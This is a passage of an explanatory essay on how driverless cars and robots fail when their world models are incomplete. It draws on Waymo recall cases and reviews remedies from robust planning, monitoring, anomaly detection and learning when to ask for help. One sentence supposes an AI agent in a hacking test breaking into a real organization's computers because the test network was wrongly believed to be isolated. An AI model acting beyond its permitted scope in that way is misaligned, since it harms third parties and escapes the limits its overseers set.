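Waymo's procedure had worked in smaller power cuts, but it did not account for a single cause making much of the fleet need help at once. The company suspended its service during the blackout and then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they would cross junctions where the traffic lights were out with less hesitation.

### Repairs that did not hold

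Waymo designed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. This feature caused no known trouble with school buses until August 2025, when the company changed a different part of the software, which predicts what other road users intend to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how a car would then stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, calculate that it was in the way, and drive past the bus.

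Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 cars to give priority to waiting for the school bus. CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 illegal passes of school buses by early December, the last of them cited after Waymo announced the fix. A year later, NHTSA began to examine whether the fix had failed. Most of the violations it was examining came after the fix, according to The Straits Times.

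Something similar happened on freeways in 2026. Six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix in April, and on 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes near San Francisco. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. Waymo updated 3,871 vehicles in June and resumed freeway trips.

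The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three Waymo cars entered another construction zone on 5 November. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company from the state's freeways, calling its cars an "imminent hazard", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states, and on 19 November it filed another recall while it was still developing the remedy.

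In April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit in San Antonio, Texas, detected water that might be too deep to cross. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car slowed down but kept going. The flood swept it away, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WPXI's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). As an interim measure, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely. These restrictions don't improve the cars' model of water, and they protect the cars only if someone can forecast the flood.

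The people who design a test can also be wrong about its setting. For example, if they test an AI agent's hacking ability on a network that they wrongly believe is cut off from the internet, the agent may break into a real organization's computers.

### Conditions, consequences or wrong values?

Each robot and vehicle case fits one of the three kinds of fault best but also fits at least one other.

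| Case | Nearest kind of fault | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner in Florida | Consequence: wet dirt spreads | Condition: cleaning works only on dry dirt |
| Gulls in Boston | Consequence: birds leave if the car edges forward | Condition: the rule "stop for obstacles" has exceptions |
| Tempe | Condition: the lane is safe only if nobody is crossing | Wrong value: the software misclassified the pedestrian |
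| Cruise pull-over | Condition: nobody is under the car | Consequence: moving drags the victim. Wrong value: side impact instead of frontal |
| Articulated bus | Wrong value: the speed of the hidden section | A general law applied in the wrong direction |
| Towed pickup | Condition: a vehicle moves normally only if nothing is towing it | Wrong value: the predicted path |
| Traffic officer | Condition: the order to stop has ended | Wrong default about what persists |
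| Power cut | Condition: help comes quickly only if few cars ask | Consequence: waiting cars worsen the jam |
| School buses | Consequence: a software change altered an older feature | Wrong value: the priority of not blocking a bus |
| Flooded road | Wrong value: how dangerous the water was | Condition: slowing down is enough only in shallow water |
| Closed freeway lanes | Wrong value: the priority of other hazards | Condition: the lane is open |

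The Cruise collision can be placed in any column, and each placement suggests a different repair. An engineer who thinks the model left out a condition would add a sensor under the car, while one who thinks the model had a wrong value would improve the program that classifies impacts.

Few of these cases look like pure unknown unknowns. The software had some way of representing pedestrians, school buses, flood water, construction zones and dark traffic lights, and the fault usually lay in an exceptional case or a combination of conditions. This may partly reflect how people investigate failures. A company can describe a fault in a recall report only if its engineers can trace it through records of what the sensors and software registered. A failure caused by something no sensor recorded is more likely to remain unexplained.

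### What the cases cannot show

An accident doesn't by itself prove that the model caused it. The South Korean vacuum cleaner may have failed because its sensors couldn't tell hair from dust. In San Antonio the software did detect the water, so the cause may have been a goal that gave too little weight to stopping. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, regardless of what the software left out.

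Sometimes there may be no fault to find, because even a car with an excellent model can hit someone who comes into view too late. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. Investigators have to work out how fast a careful driver would have been going there at that hour, with other children about.

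The cases are also a biased sample. Newspapers are more likely to report a robot vacuum cleaner that spreads faeces than one that leaves a faint mark on a rug. Waymo appears so often largely because it runs by far the biggest driverless service in the country and its recall reports are public. We can't infer from this whether its models are worse than those of a company with 50 cars.

Above all, a list of failures doesn't show how often the systems met the same conditions. Waymo's figure of 7,000 junctions is a rare count of this kind, but the company doesn't say how many of those crossings involved a long delay. The November freeway incidents show that the June repair was incomplete, but judging whether it helped would require knowing how many construction zones the cars passed before and after it.

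### Crash rates

The Los Angeles Times reports that crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, but its analysis of federal data found that crashes per million miles were falling.

Waymo claims that its cars have 80 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, 91 per cent fewer with serious injuries and 92 per cent fewer involving pedestrians, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. If these figures are even roughly right, they are strong evidence against inferring from the recalls that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. People have incomplete models too. They also misjudge floods and drive past stopped school buses, but their mistakes don't lead to recall reports.

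But these are the company's own figures, and they cover only crashes. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault or the closed freeway lanes, and a car that blocks a junction during a blackout may not hit anything. A fleet can have an excellent crash rate and still handle unlisted conditions badly. The comparison also depends on where the cars drive. When Waymo withdraws them from flood-prone roads, its crash rate may improve even though the software handles floodwater no better, while many people still have to drive on those roads.

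Rates are least informative about the rarest and worst events. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash every 100 million miles. An equally dangerous fleet would still have a 37 per cent chance of driving its first 100 million miles without a fatal crash, and Waymo had reported only a little more than that distance by December 2025. A rate is also an average over the places and weather in which the cars have already driven. A company that expands to a new city, like the owner who moved the door-pushing robot from an office to a hospital, is relying on experience from somewhere else.

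## How can an agent act well when its model is known to be incomplete?

A company that sends driverless taxis to a new city can't list in advance everything that might happen. But it can plan for several possible models instead of one, make the cars check their predictions as they drive, and have them ask for help when something looks strange. Each method still needs somebody to list something beforehand, such as possible models, useful measurements or kinds of mistake.

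### Planning for the worst case

A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition model P with a set of models 𝒫, called the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy π that does best under whichever model in the set suits it least:

max over π of [ min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P) ]

where R(π, P) is the expected sum of discounted rewards. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary then picks the worst model for it. He traces such problems back to 1973, while *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) cites two papers from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

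The box and the rug give a two-model example. As before, crossing is worth 6 points if the box is clean and −4 if it is muddy, and going round is worth 3 either way. Under the max-min rule, the robot compares the worst results, −4 for crossing and 3 for going round, so it goes round no matter how often boxes are muddy. If a fifth of them are muddy, crossing every time would average 4 points a trip, 1 more than going round.

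An agent that can learn during its task doesn't have to be so cautious. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, a robot repeatedly chooses between two corridors. One leads to a room where it earns 1 point and the other to an empty room, and the two models differ only in which corridor leads to which room. Each round trip takes two steps, and γ is 0.9.

| Policy | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|
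| Always take the same corridor | 0 |
| Toss a coin on every trip | 2.37 |
| Toss a coin once, then use whichever corridor has the points | 4.29 |
| Know the right corridor from the start | 4.74 |

The third policy does well because a wrong choice costs only one trip and reveals which model is true.

Grand-Clément proves that finding the worst model is NP-hard in general, even for a single fixed policy. In the proof, only one state gives a reward, and the most damaging model, if the network allows it, sends the agent on a tour of every other state before it returns. A fast method for finding the worst model would therefore also quickly decide whether a network has such a tour, which is a well-known hard problem.

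Researchers usually avoid this by assuming that the uncertainty set is rectangular. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) explains the most common version, in which the adversary can choose the worst probabilities for each state and action separately. The agent can then compute state values by updating them repeatedly, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most γ.

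But *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018) points out that rectangular sets can make an agent too cautious, because real uncertainties often have a common cause. Suppose a drone flies to a house and back in a steady wind. The leg against the wind takes 10 minutes and the other takes 4, so the trip takes 14 minutes whichever way the wind blows. If the adversary may choose the wind separately for each leg, the worst case is 20 minutes, and a drone with a 16-minute battery will not attempt a trip it could make safely.

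Engineers can build the uncertainty set from data. If the set has a 95 per cent chance of containing the true model, the policy has at least a 95 per cent chance of doing at least as well as its worst-case value. This guarantee covers sampling error but not a change of place, such as the door-pushing robot's move from the office to the hospital.

Dietterich warns that planning against an unrestricted adversary often produces very poor plans, and recommends giving the adversary a budget. One way is to maximize the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst tenth. In his example, this raised that average from 3.06 to 3.94 but considerably reduced the reward in the better outcomes. He cites a proof by Chow and colleagues that the resulting policy is also the best against an adversary that can multiply the model's transition probabilities, provided the product of the multipliers along any path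 is at most 10.

This adversary can't introduce an event that has zero probability in the model, because ten times zero is still zero. Other uncertainty sets can allow such an event, but only if the model has states to describe it. Robust planning therefore has the same limit as domain randomization. If no model in the set has a variable for mud, the worst case doesn't include a dirty rug.

### Sensing instead of predicting

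Rodney Brooks argued in 1990 that the world is its own best model, because it's always up to date and contains every detail. On this view a robot should look at its surroundings often instead of relying on a stored description.

Suppose a robot's wheels have worn down, so it travels 2 per cent less far than its model predicts. If it drives 10 metres by counting wheel turns, it stops 20 centimetres short. If it measures its distance from a wall after every metre and corrects itself, it is never more than about 2 centimetres out. The designer only has to choose a quantity to measure and tell the robot what it should be, without listing wear as a possible cause of error.

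Execution monitoring combines this idea with planning. The planner by Martin and Thielscher works as follows:

1. It finds a plan on the assumption that nothing is abnormal.
2. It carries out one action at a time and checks the result.
3. If an action fails, it looks for an abnormality that would explain the failure, starting with the kinds that the designer ranked as most likely.
4. It adds that abnormality to its description of the present state and makes a new plan.

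If Robbie can't move a block, for example, the program can attribute the failure to either the block or the gripper. It can replace its explanation later if another fits better. When nothing goes wrong, the monitoring requires no extra reasoning. The search usually considers one fault at a time, which Martin and Thielscher think is enough for most of their intended uses.

The program can choose only among abnormalities the designer has listed. A simpler program could skip the explanation, record what it sees and plan again from there. It wouldn't need a list, but it might keep trying to lift a block that is glued down.

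Feedback works only if the agent can detect the error, has time to react and can repair the damage. A robot without a dirt sensor can't detect the dirty rug. A robot that moves too fast for its sensors can't react in time. At 1 metre per second, a robot that checks the floor twice a second and needs 30 centimetres to stop may travel up to 80 centimetres after the edge of a staircase comes within range. If its sensor reaches only 60 centimetres ahead, it may fall. Checking ten times a second reduces the distance to at most 40 centimetres.

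Even perfect sensing can't undo an irreversible effect. Saisubramanian and colleagues contrast marks on a wall, which somebody can paint over, with a broken vase. To save the vase, the robot has to act on a prediction, before the vase breaks. Irreversible effects also make learning by trial less valuable. If the wrong corridor ended in a staircase that destroyed the robot, the policy of tossing a coin once would be worth 2.37 instead of 4.29, because half the robots would never make a second trip.

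One approach is to give the agent extra reward for remaining able to do tasks it might face later, as Krakovna and colleagues do in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*. A robot that might later have to carry a vase then has a reason not to break it. But it also has a reason to stop a guest from eating the last sandwich, because someone might later ask it to serve sandwiches.

To prevent such interference, the method counts only tasks that would still be possible if the robot had followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. Krakovna and colleagues show that this works when each action has only one possible outcome, and they tested it in simple grid worlds. The designer doesn't have to list each side effect, but Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that the agent's state description has to include whatever the side effects change.

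### Noticing what the model lacks

A program may be able to detect that something is unfamiliar without knowing what it is. Usually, an anomaly detector scores each input before the main program uses it. If the score is above a threshold, the system rejects the input or requests help.

An early example is NavLab, a self-driving van of the early 1990s. Its neural network predicted a steering angle from a camera image and also tried to reconstruct the image. A poor reconstruction suggested the network had seen few similar scenes, so its steering might be wrong. Dietterich, who describes the van in his 2024 progress report, says very few people can get this method to work with modern deep networks.

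Other detectors use the network's internal features. Researchers measure their performance by the chance that a random novel image gets a higher anomaly score than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Dietterich reports a test with 80 familiar classes of image and 20 novel ones. Two standard methods that look for unusual combinations of features scored 0.51 and 0.44. A simpler method, which treats an image as novel if the highest raw score the network gives any class is low, scored 0.72. Across the tests he reviewed, this method scored between 0.73 and 0.91.

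A detector with those scores can still raise many false alarms. In an earlier experiment, Dietterich's group trained a detector on the letters A and B and tested it on the whole alphabet. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs. Suppose a robot's detector performed like this and one door in 100 was of a new kind. Out of 10,000 doors, it would flag 95 of the 100 new ones but also 4,950 ordinary ones, so 98 per cent of its alarms would be false.

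Detecting a lasting change is easier, because the evidence accumulates. A program can compare its latest results with earlier ones and raise an alarm if they differ too much. Suppose the door-pushing robot fails three times in its first 20 attempts at the hospital, which is about what we would expect at the hospital's true failure rate. At the office's failure rate of 2 per cent, three or more failures in 20 attempts would happen less than 1 per cent of the time. The robot could therefore suspect a change well before its pooled average moved much. But it would already have failed to open several doors, which would be unacceptable if each failure injured somebody.

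Some dangers leave no anomaly in the records. Dietterich imagines a driverless car that must stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees the car and jumps out of the way. The car's log shows a gap of 2 metres, so the software finds no fault, although the car would have come too close if the pedestrian hadn't jumped. To catch this near miss, the software has to predict what the pedestrian would otherwise have done, which requires a model of how pedestrians behave.

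Once an alarm goes off, the system needs a safe response and then a repair. Stopping isn't always safe, as San Francisco's power cut showed when taxis stood still in junctions. Engineers can often deal with a new kind of object by collecting pictures of it and retraining the classifier, but a new hazard may require new state variables and sensors. Dietterich said in 2024 that only people were detecting and compensating for such disturbances.

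Some experimental agents repair part of their own model when researchers change the rules of an environment. Hydra, which Shiwali Mohan, Wiktor Piotrowski and colleagues described in 2024, plans in tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and playing a version of Angry Birds. It compares what happens with what its model predicted. If they differ too much, it searches for changes to the model, such as a new value for gravity, that would make its predictions match what happened, and then plans with the repaired model.

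This lets the agent adapt without relearning the task from scratch. But the designers choose which parts of the model the search may change. If the environment gains a force that the model can't represent, the agent can only imitate its effects by adjusting other quantities, much as tuning a simulator's friction can hide an unrelated error.

### Learning where to ask for help

People can detect mistakes that the agent can't represent. Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018), in *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, consider a driving agent trained in a simulator without ambulances. It can't distinguish a road with an ambulance from one without, so it doesn't pull over. They call a simulator state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent.

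A single report of an unacceptable action proves that a state is a blind spot, but the state may be unsafe even if every report so far has been of an acceptable action. For example, if a fifth of the boxes are muddy, a robot that pushes ten boxes across the rug will leave it clean about one time in nine.

Their method has four steps:

1. The agent learns a policy in simulation.
2. A helper who can see the real situation either corrects the agent as it acts or demonstrates the task.
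3. A program combines the conflicting reports about each state, and a classifier uses them to estimate how likely other states are to be blind spots.
4. When that estimate passes a threshold, the agent asks the helper what to do.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested the method on two simple computer games, with a program as the helper. In one, a version of *Flappy Bird*, the agent has to fly low near copper pipes but can't tell them from steel ones. The table gives results with a lenient helper, which flags only fairly serious mistakes.

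| How the agent decides when to ask | Reward | Share of decisions on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| It never asks | −316 | 0% |
| It always asks | 13 | 100% |
| It learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
| It learned from demonstrations and treats every difference from the helper as a possible mistake | −186 | 23% |
| It learned from demonstrations, and the helper then reviewed the differences | −373 | 5% |

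With corrections, the agent avoided about 58 per cent of the loss while asking about one decision in seven. It did worse with reviewed demonstrations than if it had never asked. In those demonstrations, the helper flew low from the start and so never got into danger. The helper also reviewed the agent's early choices and found them acceptable, so the agent learned that those states were safe, flew high and got into trouble that the demonstrations, like the careful housekeeper's records, did not cover.

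When a helper corrects an agent, the helper sees the situations the agent actually gets into but has to intervene in time. Corrections are therefore a poor way to learn about irreversible harm unless the agent moves slowly or practises somewhere safe.

This method doesn't require anyone to list the missing features, but it does assume that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. For example, an agent with no category for ambulances may still observe that one is larger than most vehicles. If nothing the robot observes correlates with mud, it would have to ask about all 1,000 crossings to prevent 200 dirty rugs. That may still be acceptable if the owner is at home and only needs to glance at the box.

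People who help an agent have blind spots too. In a 2019 follow-up paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied how to estimate both the person's and the agent's blind spots, so that control could pass to whichever was less likely to make a mistake.

### Side effects and slack

An agent can also learn how bad its side effects are, and accept a somewhat worse result in its main task to avoid them. In *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020) propose a method that keeps the agent's original model and adds a penalty for side effects, which the agent learns after deployment from people's feedback or its own exploration.

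The designer or owner also sets a slack δ, the largest loss in the main task that the agent may accept. If V* is the best possible value for the main task, the agent considers only policies whose main-task value is at least V* − δ and chooses the one with the lowest expected penalty. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step and has three routes.

| Route | Steps | Penalty for side effects |
|---|---|---|
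| Straight across the rug | 4 | 10 |
| Over one corner of the rug | 5 | 5 |
| Round the rug | 7 | 0 |

With no slack, the robot must take the four-step route. With a slack of 1 or 2 it goes over the corner, and with a slack of 3 it goes round. The owner has to decide how much delay to allow, but not how many steps a clean rug is worth.

If every route crosses a rug, the robot takes the least harmful one within the slack and still delivers the box. That is sensible for a dirty rug, but because the main task has priority, the robot would also choose a route that endangered a child if every route within the slack did. A larger penalty wouldn't help, because the penalty only ranks the routes that the slack allows. Saisubramanian and colleagues therefore exclude safety-critical effects. For those, they would redesign the model and test it extensively before using the agent again. An agent that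 learns from complaints may also have to cause the harm before anybody complains.

Zhang, Durfee and Singh's agent starts by assuming that it may not change anything it is unsure about. If it can't find a plan, it asks a person which of those things it may change. In a later version, it stops if no safe plan exists. This approach works better for a vase than slack does, but the agent needs a list of the features it might change.

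*Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020), a short paper, reports that the slack method reduced side effects in three test domains. The results depended on the kind of feedback, because each kind introduced its own bias. *Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to agents that work together and reports that it did better than methods without cooperation in two domains.

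The agent doesn't have to observe the side effect, since it can infer from the penalty that something was wrong. But without a variable for mud, it can learn only an average penalty for crossing rugs with boxes, and whether it avoids rugs altogether then depends on the slack.

### Adding a possibility to the list

When a robot encounters its first badge reader, it has to add a possibility to its model and decide what to do with its old probabilities. Bayes' rule doesn't cover this, because it only redistributes probability among possibilities already in the model.

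The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed an answer in 2013 called reverse Bayesianism. If A and B are events that the agent already knew about, their relative probabilities should stay the same after the discovery:

P′(A) / P′(B) = P(A) / P(B)

Suppose the robot used to think that a stuck door had a 60 per cent chance of being wedged and a 40 per cent chance of having a jammed hinge. If it now assigns a 50 per cent chance that a badge reader is the cause, the other two fall to 30 and 20 per cent, which keeps their ratio at 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine the 50 per cent figure.

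Karni and Vierø proved that an agent must revise its beliefs in this way if its choices before and after the discovery satisfy certain axioms. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that a discovery can be a good reason to change the old ratios. The robot's odds of 49 to 1 that a door will open came from an office without badge readers, so it should probably lower those odds when it learns that some doors have badge readers.

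A defender can reply that the robot has learned two things. It has become aware of badge readers, which leaves the odds unchanged, and it has evidence that this door has one, which changes the odds in the ordinary way. The distinction is clear in theory, but to use the evidence, the robot needs to know how often locked and unlocked doors have badge readers, and it has only just seen its first one.

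In 2017 Karni and Vierø extended the theory to agents that expect to discover something they can't yet describe. Such an agent might give something up to keep its plan flexible. The theory doesn't explain how a robot could recognise a badge reader as a new kind of thing, so the robot would still need a person or a learning program to supply the new variable.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

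An agent that can't name the missing possibilities might represent its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, an approach called imprecise probability. One common rule is to find each action's lowest expected value across the set, then choose the action for which that value is highest.

Suppose the robot thinks that between 10 and 40 per cent of boxes are muddy. Crossing the rug is then worth between 2 and 5 points on average. Going round is worth 3, which is more than the worst case for crossing, so the robot goes round. If it narrows the range to between 10 and 25 per cent, crossing is worth at least 3.5 points and is the better choice. Unlike the robot that planned for a definitely muddy box, this one can use rough information about how common mud is. Dietterich mentions credal networks, which store such sets of probabilities compactly, but exact calculations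 with them are generally intractable.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, develops this approach for agents that learn. It is meant for worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe completely. Each hypothesis is a set of distributions and can specify some features of the world while leaving the rest open.

This could help the Bayesian learner that became nearly certain of one of its two false models of a door. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis could specify only that at least 30 of every 100 pushes succeed, which could be true even if a complicated timetable controlled the door. If each success earns 1 point, the robot can count on an average of at least 0.3 points a push. It will choose pushing the door over a task that earns 0.25 points, but it will choose a task that earns 0.4 points over pushing the door, even if the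 door opens half the time.

Infra-Bayesianism also changes how an agent updates its beliefs. If an agent updates every distribution in its set and then plans for the worst one, it may abandon a plan it had good reason to adopt. Kosoy and Appel's rule prevents this by also tracking the value the agent could have expected from events that didn't happen.

The proved results concern learning. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose outcomes it can describe only by sets of probability distributions. For certain families of hypotheses, she gave an algorithm and proved a limit on how far its total reward can fall below what the true hypothesis guarantees. That guaranteed reward is a weaker standard than the best reward possible in the real world, but the agent can meet it without a complete model.

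These guarantees require at least one of the partial hypotheses to be true. The theory is still mostly mathematics, whereas robust Markov decision processes already have practical algorithms. Infra-Bayesianism also doesn't fix an incomplete reward function, so an agent whose reward function omits dirt would still dirty the rug.
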